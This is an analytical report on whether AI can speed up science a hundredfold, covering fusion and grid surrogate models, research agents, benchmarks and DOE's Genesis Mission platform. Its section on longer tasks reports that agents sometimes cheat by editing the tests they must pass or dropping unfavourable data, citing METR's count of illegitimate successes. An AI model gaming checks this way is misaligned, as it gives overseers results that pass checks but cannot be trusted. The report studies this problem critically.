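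### Results in fusion and power grids

The largest speed-ups come from narrow problems. In 2025 Berkeley Lab, a DOE laboratory in California, described work with the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory on how radio waves heat a plasma. The simulation can take minutes, and the surrogates, AI models trained on it, are about a million times faster. The lead researcher, Álvaro Sánchez Villar, said the surrogates preserve accuracy, though the laboratory's account includes no error figure. They cover two machines, one at Princeton and one in France.

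Dasbach and colleagues built a broader surrogate with eight inputs, including the size of the machine. It covers tokamaks smaller than any of today's large ones through to designs bigger than ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France. In the conditions that matter most for a reactor, the median error in temperature where the plasma meets the wall was 11 to 12%. They found a serious problem when they tested whether their networks could be used to work out other quantities.

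To predict whether a wall will survive, an engineer needs to know how much heat flows into it, which depends on differences in temperature between neighbouring cells. In the hottest cases these differences were less than 0.001 eV, far smaller than the network's errors. The predicted temperatures looked right, but the differences between them were mostly noise. The median error in peak heat flow was 170% over all test cases and 310% in the hottest group.

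Dasbach and colleagues fixed this by starting SOLPS-ITER from the predicted state and running it for 1,000 steps. The median error over all cases fell to 12%. The method is still 100 to 1,000 times faster than a simulation from scratch, though considerably slower than the network alone. For problems like this one, that range seems a fairer estimate of the speedup for a trustworthy answer than a millionfold.

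Surrogates for power grids have a similar weakness. The flow along a line depends on the difference between the voltages at its two ends, so small errors in opposite directions can distort the calculated flow more than larger errors in the same direction. *Physics-Informed but Not Physics-Consistent* (2026) finds that a surrogate can predict voltages accurately and still give values that together violate the laws of power flow. It recommends judging surrogates by the direction of their errors as well as the size.

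The hundredfold gain Gil cites for the Brookhaven grid model is plausible and has precedent. *Expediting AC Contingency Analysis using a Basecase Machine Learning Model* (2026) cites an earlier paper with "100x acceleration" in its title. Deploying such models in control rooms is harder. *Enhancing Power Flow Estimation*, the 2025 paper that gives MISO's figures, concludes that most existing surrogates "fall short of practical deployment".

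The gain also depends on what the surrogate replaces. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) explains that grid operators often use quick approximations already. These can miss dangerous voltages that a good surrogate might catch, so switching to one could improve accuracy without saving any time.

### AlphaFold and the data behind it

Gil uses the protein model AlphaFold as his benchmark for a breakthrough, but it is an odd precedent for this part of his talk because its training data came from experiments. The chemist Christian Anfinsen argued in his 1972 Nobel lecture that the sequence of a protein's building blocks fully determines its shape. But computing the shape from physics was nearly impossible because a typical protein could fold in an astronomical number of ways. Manyika, a senior executive at Google, which owns AlphaFold's developer, writes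 in *Introductory Notes* (2026) that the system learned from data and avoided the need for costly simulations.

The data came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of laboratory results. *Black-box data* (Naef and Bronstein, 2026) estimates that thousands of biologists produced it, at a cost of up to $50 billion. That upper figure is more than 150 times the $320 million that DOE announced for AI projects in December 2025. The field also had a well-defined question and a regular competition, CASP, that showed whether predictions were improving.

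Few fields have all this. Naef and Bronstein, who have roles at a company that generates data for biological AI, give the example of structures of proteins bound to drug molecules. A set of 11,016 good structures covers more than 500 protein families, but over 45% come from ten families because drug companies keep studying the same targets. Predictions for these complexes are much less accurate than for single proteins. Researchers also seldom publish failed experiments, although training an AI model requires examples of what does not work.

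Simulation could fill some of these gaps, which is the best argument for Gil's idea. A laboratory can run as many cases as it has computing time for, spread them evenly and keep the failures. DOE is unusually well placed to do this. Gil told Congress that it operates the three most powerful publicly benchmarked supercomputers in the world. But simulated results are calculations that may be wrong, unlike the protein structures in the archive, which were measured.

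### The limits of learning from simulation

A surrogate is most reliable for cases that lie between its training examples. Outside that range, training doesn't ensure accurate predictions, and the usual test doesn't reveal the errors because the runs held back for testing come from the same range as those used for training. The Oak Ridge surrogate covers one magnetic arrangement in one tokamak with one fuel. Diaw and colleagues say it needs to be extended to other machines and conditions.

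Much larger models trained on many kinds of simulation might do better with unfamiliar cases, which is part of the hope behind the foundation models in Trump's order. Dasbach and colleagues tested this idea on a small scale by taking a network trained on thousands of simplified simulations and retraining it on a small set of more detailed ones for ITER. The retrained network worked, but no better than a new one trained on the ITER simulations alone. Both networks were tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence against much larger models doing better.

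Rare events are hard to predict even inside the training range. If one grid state in 1,000 leads to a blackout, 1,000 randomly chosen training runs have a 37% chance of including no blackouts. A model that never predicts a blackout would be right 99.9% of the time. Simulations of extreme cases are also the most likely to fail and produce no training data. Active learning helps with both problems, because researchers can run more simulations where the model is uncertain or the consequences are serious. *Efficient dataset construction using active learning and uncertainty-aware neural networks* (2025) applies the approach to turbulence in fusion plasmas. Active learning can still miss a danger if the networks used to estimate uncertainty all give the same wrong answer with high confidence.

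Active learning cannot correct errors in the simulation itself. To make thousands of runs feasible, Dasbach and colleagues used a simplified description of the gas around the plasma. Their surrogate reproduced the effects of this simplification, including cooling that starts in the wrong place. Its predictions agreed well with measurements from JET at moderate densities, but at high density it underestimated nearly tenfold the amount of nitrogen needed to cool the exhaust. They concluded that their surrogate was probably much closer to the simulations than the simulations were to reality.

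Materials research has the same problem. Common forms of density functional theory, the standard way to calculate a material's properties, underestimate the band gap, which largely determines whether a material conducts electricity. A surrogate trained on those results would underestimate it too. A committee of networks would not reveal the error, because they would all have learned it from the same calculations.

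One response is to build more physics into the model. Gil told Congress that the mission would use "physics-aware AI". A common method adds a penalty to the training error whenever a prediction breaks a known law, such as the conservation of energy. This makes violations less likely but doesn't rule them out, as the grid results show. Returning the prediction to the real equations, as Dasbach and colleagues did, gives a stronger guarantee but takes more computation. Both methods make a surrogate match the equations more closely, so neither corrects for anything the equations leave out.

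According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Accelerating Science with Artificial Intelligence*, Gil and the Stanford physicist Kathryn Moler wrote in an editorial for *Science* that hybrid models, which combine AI with traditional simulation, would add to existing methods rather than replace them. They also wanted checks against real-world data. Gil's remarks at AEI, as reported, left this out.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California has gone furthest in making such checks part of the training. Its National Ignition Facility (NIF) fires lasers at small capsules of fuel to produce fusion. Brian Spears, a physicist there, told LLNL's magazine that a surrogate that reproduces everything in the simulation code may still not be good enough, because the code predicts experiments imperfectly. His team therefore trains a network on many simulations, then retrains part of it on a few experimental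 results, which can correct what it learned from the simulations.

In December 2022 NIF achieved ignition, getting more energy out of the fuel than the lasers had delivered to the target. LLNL reported that its model had predicted a 50.2% chance of success for that design, compared with 17.3% for the previous record shot. A later version of the work, published in *Science*, put the chance at 74%, according to Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*. The model correctly rated the new design as more likely to succeed, but a single success is compatible with either 50.2% or 74%. LLNL would need many more ignition attempts to find out which was closer, and it also needs them to retrain the model.

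## AI agents that carry out the steps of research

A surrogate model speeds up one step of a project, but Gil also claimed at AEI that AI agents could take on a whole "complex scientific chain", which he said was science fiction five years earlier. By December 2026 agents could do long stretches of research done entirely on a computer, and they had solved famous problems in mathematics. They were weaker at choosing what to work on and still could not use most laboratory instruments.

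The phrase "science fiction" is a little unfair to earlier work. In 2009 Ross King and colleagues described Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and ran the experiments to test them. But Adam worked in one narrow area of biology, using knowledge its builders had encoded. The agents Gil meant run on general language models, so people can use the same agent to study yeast or batteries.

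The Department of Energy is paying teams to try using AI agents in research. Its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) names 278 projects, chosen in July, that will "develop and demonstrate" AI-enabled workflows with agent software from the mission's platform. The projects were just starting, so the best evidence on agents in 2026 comes from outside the mission.

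### One question, from reading to result

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a cheap coating could stop a battery's solid electrolyte, which carries charge between the electrodes, from reacting with lithium metal. The agent is a language model with access to the laboratory's software and equipment.

The agent starts by finding papers on coatings, extracting the compounds that people have tried, and writing a summary with references. A simple program can check that each reference exists and that each number appears in the paper cited. Omissions are harder to detect, so a chemist who knows the field decides whether the summary is good enough to build on.

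The agent then proposes, say, 40 compounds and a reason why each might work. Software for this step already exists. *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (Wiggers, 2026) lists tools from the Allen Institute for AI that generate and test hypotheses or turn a large body of literature into candidate theories. The agent can discard compounds that contradict known chemistry, but the chemist has to choose among the rest because no program can determine which are worth a year's work.

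To design the experiment, the agent decides which compounds to simulate, how many samples to make and what to compare them with. A statistical calculation can show whether there are enough samples to detect the expected effect. A person approves the plan because mistakes after this point waste materials and machine time.

An agent can run a simulation with little supervision. The program usually shows when it has failed to settle on an answer, and the agent can test the settings on a compound whose behaviour chemists already know. The agent can also send instructions to robotic equipment that weighs powders, heats them and measures the product. Scales and thermometers detect some errors, but someone still has to load the powders and repair the robot.

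The agent analyses the measurements by writing more code, and a second agent can repeat the analysis from the raw data using a different method. The chemist asks whether something else, such as moisture in the furnace, could explain the result.

Finally, the agent recommends whether to repeat the experiment, try another compound or give up, and the person in charge of the budget decides. The recommendation is the hardest step to check because it may be months before anyone knows whether it was good.

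### How errors accumulate

If each step succeeds with probability p, and mistakes are independent and never corrected, the chance that all n steps succeed is pⁿ. An agent that is 95% reliable at each step completes 20 steps about 36% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable does so about 82% of the time. To complete all 20 steps 90% of the time, an agent would have to be about 99.5% reliable at each step.

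Checking improves the odds a great deal. Suppose a check after each step catches a share c of the mistakes and never rejects good work, and the agent tries again whenever the check fails. Each attempt is right with probability p, wrong and caught with probability (1 − p)c, or wrong and missed. The caught attempts start over, so the step ends correctly with this probability:

p / (1 − (1 − p)c)

The table applies the formula to 20 steps at 95% reliability.

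| Share of mistakes caught | Each step ends correctly | All 20 steps end correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| 50% | 97.4% | 59% |
| 90% | 99.5% | 90% |
| 99% | 99.95% | 99% |

When the check catches 90% of mistakes, the agent needs only about 21 attempts to complete the 20 steps. Repeating a calculation takes almost no time, but repeating a six-week experiment adds six weeks. Checking early also helps, because with a perfect check only at the end of the chain, the agent would have to run the whole chain 2.8 times on average, or about 56 steps.

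The formula overstates the benefit of repeated attempts because it treats them as independent. An agent that has misunderstood the question will probably misunderstand it again, and a second agent built on the same language model may make the same mistake.

A physics test from a group in Shanghai shows how errors accumulate across steps and how checking with tools catches only some of them. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models 63 problems that involved deriving published results, most of them in four parts. The best model got 88% of the parts right but only 68% of the whole problems. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved about 61% of the four-part problems, so its mistakes were somewhat bunched together. On a second set of problems, Zhang and colleagues compared answers with and without tools for algebra and literature search. With tools, calculation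 errors fell from 123 to 67, but conceptual errors stayed at about the same level. An algebra program can catch a wrong sign but will still solve an equation that doesn't fit the problem.

### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks that every line follows from earlier ones. In the formula, c is practically 1. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem people care about, but that is much less work than reading the proof.

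With a check this good, even an unreliable agent is useful. If one attempt in 100 produces a correct proof, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one, and the program identifies it. Without the program, a mathematician would have to search 300 attempts for about three correct proofs.

Quick checks also help developers train models. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat what it did in successful attempts, so developers need a fast way to tell which attempts succeeded. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can verify answers, and warned that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

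In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof, along with a formal version, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can break down after a finite time. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. Agents also proved the "dying percolation conjecture", a long-standing problem about connections in random networks. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists these results and notes that some of the people prompting the agents had no formal mathematical expertise. In November a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* of having heard that month about a Lean proof produced via Anthropic's Claude.

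People had already asked all of these questions and considered them important, so an agent that solves them has skipped the research step of deciding what is worth proving.

### Calculations in theoretical physics

No program like Lean can check most arguments in physics, but many calculations have a definite answer. Chandra, Mahajan and more than 30 other scientists therefore built a test from 50 unpublished problems whose answers were numbers that an agent could not plausibly guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and specialists in neighbouring areas much longer. Each agent could search the web and write programs, but had no human help.

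OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 problems right. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got 46, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model that anyone can download, got 27. Astra cost $116 in total, or $2.33 per problem. A day of an expert's time costs at least a few hundred dollars, so the cost of this kind of task has fallen about a hundredfold, not counting the cost of checking the answer.

The physicists first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but then found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Once corrected, those solutions matched Astra's answers. For work like this, an agent may now be better at checking an expert's work than the expert is at checking the agent's.

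Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once, so another run would give slightly different scores. They had advised contributors to publish any important result instead of donating it to the test. This left "turn-the-crank" problems, which apply known methods to a new case. Such problems are a large part of a physicist's work, and until recently they were a common way to train graduate students.

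The jump in performance is hard to measure. Hugging Face's *physics-intern* lists 30.6% as the best score in May 2026 on CritPt, another test of research-level physics. According to Epoch AI, Argonne National Laboratory, a DOE laboratory, led the work on CritPt with the University of Illinois. Chandra and colleagues thought their own problems were more advanced on average, and noted evidence that some physics tests contain grading errors. Better models therefore probably explain much of the difference between 30.6% and 98%, but perhaps not all of it.

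*LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) describes a test of 75 problems in quantum field theory, the theory behind particle physics. The strongest models scored above 95%, but models sometimes reached the right answer through reasoning that did not support it. This matters when the next step of the research depends on the reasoning as well as the answer.

As of October, agents had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues think this is because a concrete calculation comes late in research, after someone has chosen a theory, asked a good question about it and made the question calculable. When a problem proves too hard, a good physicist finds an easier one that is nearly as interesting. In the researchers' experience, agents do this poorly, and when asked for new problems, they dwell on details that people find dull. The researchers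 say they cannot quantify these impressions.

### Longer tasks and cheating

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a software task an AI agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an agent should complete half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By March 2026 it was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and horizons were doubling about every 129 days, according to METR figures in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

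An agent that succeeds half the time is good enough for work that is easy to check and repeat, but much less useful in the middle of a long chain of steps. If the risk of a fatal mistake were the same in every hour of work, an agent that succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks would be 80% reliable on tasks of just under four hours, and 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

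Ordinary research work seems to be harder than the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) found that, at 80% reliability, horizons estimated from METR's results were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. Real tasks often come with vague instructions and no clear test of success, and much scientific work is more like these tasks than like a software exercise.

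Some apparent successes are also false, because an agent can satisfy a check without doing the work, for instance by editing the test its program has to pass. According to Metavert, METR found that in an earlier set of tasks, at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

Even rare cheating adds up over many steps. An agent that cheated on 1% of steps would have about an 18% chance of cheating at least once in 20 steps, and one that cheated on 4% would have about a 56% chance. Cheating is also worse than an ordinary mistake because the agent produces results that pass the check. In the battery project, for example, it might drop the measurements that made a coating look bad.

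### Choosing the question

Evidence on research judgment is mixed, partly because the tests measure different skills and partly because people disagree about the right answers.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The answer key came from experienced researchers, who discussed their disagreements before settling on final scores. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the key 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers.

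With only 92 pairs, guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in most runs, so the best model's 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. This suggests that models which can solve very hard problems have not learned these researchers' sense of which problems to work on.

AI agents do better once someone has defined the problem. Sherburn (2026, *TasteVal*) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote the code so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Sherburn estimates that the best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

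There is a similar split in political science. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) had 19 models propose studies of American politics. Graders compared the proposals with summaries of papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which were which. Almost all the leading models released in 2026 beat Snyder on research design, but the graders generally found the models' questions less valuable than his. The human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were good, so it is unclear what a model would have to do to beat Snyder on this measure.

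Another test, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), avoids graders. It gave agents the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 proposals with papers from 2026. The agents anticipated broad directions about as well as researchers in those fields, but fell far behind on specific approaches. This method penalises an agent for a good idea that nobody else had, so it is a better test of whether agents think like scientists than of whether their ideas are good.

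METR's staff also asked models to do part of the staff's own job, designing new evaluations of AI. The staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The models' judgment seems to be improving, though more slowly and less measurably than their calculation.

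This is less of a problem for Gil's programme than it might be, because DOE has already picked 26 challenges and its scientists can choose the questions within them. A person who makes one good choice a week can keep many agents busy. But that person would struggle to keep up if the agents generated thousands of candidate results and had to get his or her opinion on each one.

### Robots and laboratory instruments

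Berkeley Lab, a DOE laboratory, has tried to connect AI to physical experiments in a closed loop. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) describes its system, the A-Lab. Models trained on published papers proposed recipes for compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in furnaces and put the products in an X-ray machine. Other models identified the products from their X-ray patterns. If a recipe produced too little of the target compound, the system proposed another. Over 17 days the team counted 41 successes among 58 target compounds.

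Leeman and colleagues (2024) examined the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the laboratory had not discovered any new materials. Many of the products appeared to be known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the calculations had assumed. The robots had carried out the syntheses, but the automated X-ray analysis was too weak to distinguish these compounds from the predicted materials.

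The A-Lab is a reasonable guide to what robots can do, but it says little about AI in late 2026 because its models were specialised and much less capable than today's agents. Those agents might well have flagged the X-ray results as doubtful. The case still shows why laboratory work is harder to automate than mathematics. Lean can check a formal proof automatically, but confirming what a grey powder contains may take a better instrument, a skilled person and another sample.

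Most laboratories have nothing like this. At a summit in July 2026, Dylan Qian of the laboratory automation company Medra said that it had taken twenty years to automate roughly 5% of life science instruments. Bajraktari reports this figure in *America's Next Discovery Engine* and attributes the slow progress more to data than to robotics. Published papers leave out much of what a good researcher knows, such as how a sample should look before it goes into the machine, so an agent that learns from papers will lack that knowledge.

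Qian's figure is a round estimate from someone whose company sells automation. It also counts instruments rather than the work they do, and one automated DNA sequencer can produce more data than a building full of hand-operated equipment. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents will soon run the whole scientific method in biology. A language model can improve in a few months, but a laboratory that wants to automate has to buy a robot, fit it to old instruments and train people to maintain it.

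### Where the prediction holds, and what stands in the way

Agents can already work through a chain of research steps, as Gil describes, when the research is done entirely on computers, someone supplies a good question, and the answer is easy to check. Mathematics is the clearest example. In theoretical physics, a hundredfold gain is roughly accurate for the efficiency of calculations, but not yet for the pace of discovery.

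AI research is an intermediate case. It has some of the most capable agents, its experiments run on computers, and the companies doing it have strong reasons to go faster. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. That speedup is close to the Genesis Mission's official goal of doubling, reached well within a decade, but far from a hundredfold. Experiments still take computing time, even when an agent writes the code quickly.

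In the battery project, the AI is probably no longer the main obstacle to reading, simulation or data analysis. It is still an obstacle to choosing which coating to pursue and noticing when a result is too good to be true. Sample-making is limited mostly by a shortage of equipment that an agent can operate, and money can fix that faster than twenty years of experience would suggest.

Money helps less with the final test, which checks whether the coated battery lasts. If one charge and discharge takes four hours, 1,000 cycles take 167 days. A laboratory can test 100 coatings side by side, but the first complete result still takes 167 days. An AI model might predict a battery's lifetime from its first few weeks of cycling, but researchers would first have to run enough batteries to the end of their lives to train the model and check its predictions.

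## The shared platform behind the "internet of science"

The chemist with the battery project would save time if one login gave her the models, data, supercomputers and robots she needed. Trump's order tells DOE to build such a system, the American Science and Security Platform. At AEI, Gil compared it to an internet and to a scientific instrument. By December 2026 it was closer to an instrument, because DOE chose who could use it and gave each project an allowance. Several of its most important parts did not yet work for outside teams.

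### An internet or an instrument

Broadband Breakfast did not report what Gil meant by an "internet of science." At the Amazon Web Services event in June, he used the phrase for AI agents that connect powerful classical computers with future quantum computers, according to Nextgov. An agent might find a dataset at one laboratory, run a calculation on it at another and book time on an instrument at a third.

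The ordinary internet has no single owner. Anyone can connect a computer that follows the published technical rules, and nobody has to approve its purpose. A large telescope, by contrast, has one operator, and astronomers apply for observing time.

The platform borrows some of its design from the internet. In *AI as a National Instrument for Science, Energy, and Security* (2026), Grisham, who co-leads the mission's data team, describes a federation in which each laboratory keeps its own data and controls access to it, much as a website owner does. Software connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI models use outside tools and data. Teams can also add tools they build themselves.

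Teams must win an award to use the platform, much as astronomers must compete for time on a telescope. Gil told Axios in June that DOE had received more than 5,000 proposals, a record for the department. By late July, it had made 278 awards, about one for every 18 proposals.

The internet grew out of ARPANET, a US military research network that only approved institutions could join, and Gil's platform may open up too. To follow the same path, it would have to let universities and companies run parts of it and admit their own users. That would give them much more control than adding a tool to DOE's system does.

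The description of the platform as the "most complex and capable scientific instrument" is hard to check, because there is no agreed scale of complexity on which to compare it with, say, a particle collider. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Platform* makes the slightly weaker claim that it is "one of the most exquisite scientific instruments humans have ever built". The platform also differs from a telescope, which has an operator who calibrates it and is responsible for its readings. An answer from the platform might depend on one laboratory's data, another's simulation code and a company's language model, and a scientist who gets a wrong answer would have to work out which of them caused the error.

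The shared platform would most closely resemble the user facilities DOE has run for decades, such as X-ray sources that outside scientists apply to use. But it would be spread over many sites, and its users could add parts to it.

### From supercomputers to robots

The platform starts with computers. Simulations usually need high-precision numbers because small rounding errors can grow over many steps. AI training works with less precise numbers, so AI computers use chips that do far more calculations per second at low precision. Gil said in June that the country needed a new generation of AI supercomputers to complement DOE's simulation machines. In March the Department of Energy (2026) listed two, Equinox and Solstice, both partnerships with the chip company Nvidia and Oracle's cloud business. Gina Tourassi, Oak Ridge's computing director, said in GovCIO Media's *Oak Ridge National Lab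 Advances AI Infrastructure for Genesis Mission* that the lab is also working with cloud companies to develop supercomputers faster.

A fast network called ESnet already links the laboratories, but some datasets are too big to move easily. At Brookhaven, researchers building an AI model of nuclear and particle physics used 300 petabytes of data from the laboratory's Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), Zhang reported in February. A dedicated connection carrying 400 billion bits a second would need 69 days to copy that much. Engineers call this problem data gravity, a term DOE's former deputy chief data officer used in the title of a March talk, *From Data Gravity to Discovery* (Berl, 2026). It is often easier to run the calculation where the data is stored.

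To do that, a program needs to work with many computer centres in the same way. The American Science Cloud (AmSC), the part of the platform that outside teams log in to, is meant to make this possible. According to its *Webinar Q&A*, its developers are working on a common interface through which software can check whether a machine is available, authenticate, and submit and monitor jobs.

The models form the layer above the computers and data. A Model Access Gateway gives teams access to companies' most advanced language models. In *A National Security AI Platform*, presented at a workshop in February, Bremer (2026), who directs an AI centre at Lawrence Livermore, said the laboratories want to add hundreds of specialised scientific models. In his design, planning agents would assemble teams of other agents to propose hypotheses, set up simulations and run a robotic laboratory.

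A few labs have begun connecting physical instruments to the platform. Scientists at the Advanced Light Source, Berkeley Lab's X-ray facility, already use it and lead a project on AI for X-ray and neutron research, according to *American Science and Security Cloud*. Brookhaven used data from its accelerators for a prototype that would test how to handle very complicated experiments. Robots still need people to look after them, and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is setting up a team of specialists in autonomous experiments whom one official calls the "pit crew", according to GovCIO Media's *Federal AI Enters a Storming Phase Under the Genesis Mission*.

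### One request from a university

Suppose the battery chemist works at a university. She needs an award to join. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) explains that a small "Phase I" team must include partners from at least two of three groups: the national laboratories, industry, and universities or nonprofits. She finds a partner at a national laboratory and applies by 1 May for $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months.

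If she wins, she fills in a questionnaire about the computing her team needs and waits for approval. She then applies for an account on the American Science Cloud (AmSC). *Getting Started* lists several national laboratories whose scientists can use their existing logins, but no universities, so she creates a new account with a password of at least 16 characters. Next she asks AmSC to create her project. Her colleagues apply to join, she approves each of them, and they wait 15 minutes for the system to update.

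She can now pick a language model, generate a digital key for her software and ask which coatings are least likely to react with lithium. The gateway passes the question to the model and counts the use against her project's allowance. The model may use a tool before it answers, perhaps to look up a compound's properties.

In the full design, agents would then find measurements of similar compounds wherever they are stored, send simulations to a suitable supercomputer, and book a robotic laboratory to make the best candidates. The results, including the failures, would go back into the shared data for the next round.

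Most of that is not yet available. The American Science Cloud's *Model Access Gateway (MAG)* describes agentic workflows, data discovery and model evaluations as "planned but not yet active". Its *Frequently Asked Questions* can give the wrong impression because it lists all three as features the gateway provides. For now, she has a chat service, a basic agent builder and an interface for her own programs. She and her laboratory partner have to connect the other stages themselves.

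She also has to wait. DOE announced the awards on 22 July, almost three months after the application deadline, and each month she then spends on accounts and approvals uses up a ninth of her project. But once she has access, the gateway saves her from negotiating separate contracts with several AI companies, which helps a small team.

### The deadlines and the first working version

Trump's order set four deadlines for the platform. The evidence that DOE met them is uneven.

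| Due in 2026 | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February | Identify available computing, storage and networks | Unclear |
| 24 March | Choose first data and models, and plan how to add more | Unclear |
| 22 July | Review robotic laboratories | Unclear |
| 21 August | Seek to demonstrate a first capability on at least one challenge | DOE showed the platform on 22 July, but whether it met the order's description is arguable |

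The order does not require DOE to publish the inventory, the data plan or the robotics review, so the department may have finished all three without announcing it. Around the time of the AEI talk, Gil said the teams were on track for the coming deadlines, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026). But in early March, about three weeks before the data plan was due, Grisham still listed data-use agreements, within DOE and with universities and companies, among the major challenges.

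DOE showed the first working version at a summit in Washington on 22 July, after several delays. The demonstration was a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience, as FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported. It showed the gateway to AI models and a single login for all the participating institutions. The laboratories run separate computer systems with their own access rules, and Tourassi said that Oak Ridge had spent several months on the technical and administrative work of creating a shared login.

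The order called for an "initial operating capability" applied to one of the national challenges. Bremer's slides list that as a separate stage from the "minimum viable product" that Gil had promised for 2026, so by the laboratories' own terms the July version may have been one stage short of what the order required. DOE has another candidate for that capability in Aires Tide, a test vehicle that its nuclear weapons agency, NNSA, unveiled in June. The agency designed it with AI and supercomputers and built it with 3D printing. NNSA (2026) called it the "first tangible demonstration of the platform". As a physical product, it is more persuasive than a video about a login. But it was unveiled before outside teams had access, so it is poor evidence that the shared service works for them.

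The 278 awards cover teams from 342 institutions. DOE and its laboratories lead 87 of the projects, according to GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). Members of these teams may get access, but the number who log in regularly could be much smaller. DOE should know that number, because the order requires its annual report to the president to cover "user engagement". More than 15 federal agencies are also due to use the platform, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

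Development seems to be behind the February plan. Bremer's goals for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September included workflows with hundreds of agents, some running for days, and a shared data store that agents could read from and write to. Some laboratory teams may have these, but the gateway's users do not have the agentic workflows. The plan's goals for fiscal 2028 include a "doubling of scientific and mission productivity", years ahead of the official target. The plan was evidently a draft, since another goal for that year is "Expansion of scale [better define this]".

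In slides from about a week after the AEI talk, Grisham promised results 10 to 100 times faster in "priority science and engineering domains". If Gil had the same estimate in mind at AEI, his hundredfold prediction was the top of that range and applied only to those domains.

### Making old data AI-ready

Scientists usually store data for themselves and a few colleagues, who know what the numbers mean. A file of furnace temperatures from 2009, for example, might have a column headed "T", with no units, and use −999 to mark sensor failures. Someone might have replaced the sensor halfway through and noted the change in a paper logbook.

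A chemist who worked on the experiment would ignore the −999s, but an AI model would learn from them. If 99 readings are 700 degrees and one is −999, the average is 683, which is believable but wrong. To make the file AI-ready, someone has to mark the missing values, add the units, record the change of sensor, link each temperature to the sample in the furnace, and confirm that others have permission to use the data.

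Grisham describes three levels of documentation. The most basic is structured metadata, such as a file's date, format and location, which lets software find the file. A data card explains the dataset's background and organisation in a form that both people and AI can read. Software can produce much of the metadata and the data card. The datasheet, the most detailed level, records how scientists made the data, what it is good for and where it misleads. People are meant to write datasheets, perhaps from an AI draft, because the purpose is to capture what the specialists know but never wrote down.

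Datasheets take time to write, which is why Grisham reserves them for published, "elite" datasets. As an invented example, if each datasheet took two days and the laboratories wanted 10,000 of them, one person would need 20,000 working days, or about 87 years.

Better AI should reduce the work considerably. An agent can compare thousands of files, guess that "T" is in Celsius, and notice that the readings jump on a certain day. But it cannot tell from the readings alone whether the sensor or the furnace changed. If the logbook is lost and the chemist has retired, it may be impossible to find out. Brookhaven has a particular reason to hurry, because RHIC finished its last run in February and the people who understand its data will move on.

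New data is easier because a laboratory can record the units and settings as the experiment runs. The mission's data team also wants to store every response and step of reasoning that the platform's agents produce. This could preserve failed attempts, but it could also fill the archive with confidently stated mistakes. Someone would have to label the faulty reasoning before training another model on it.

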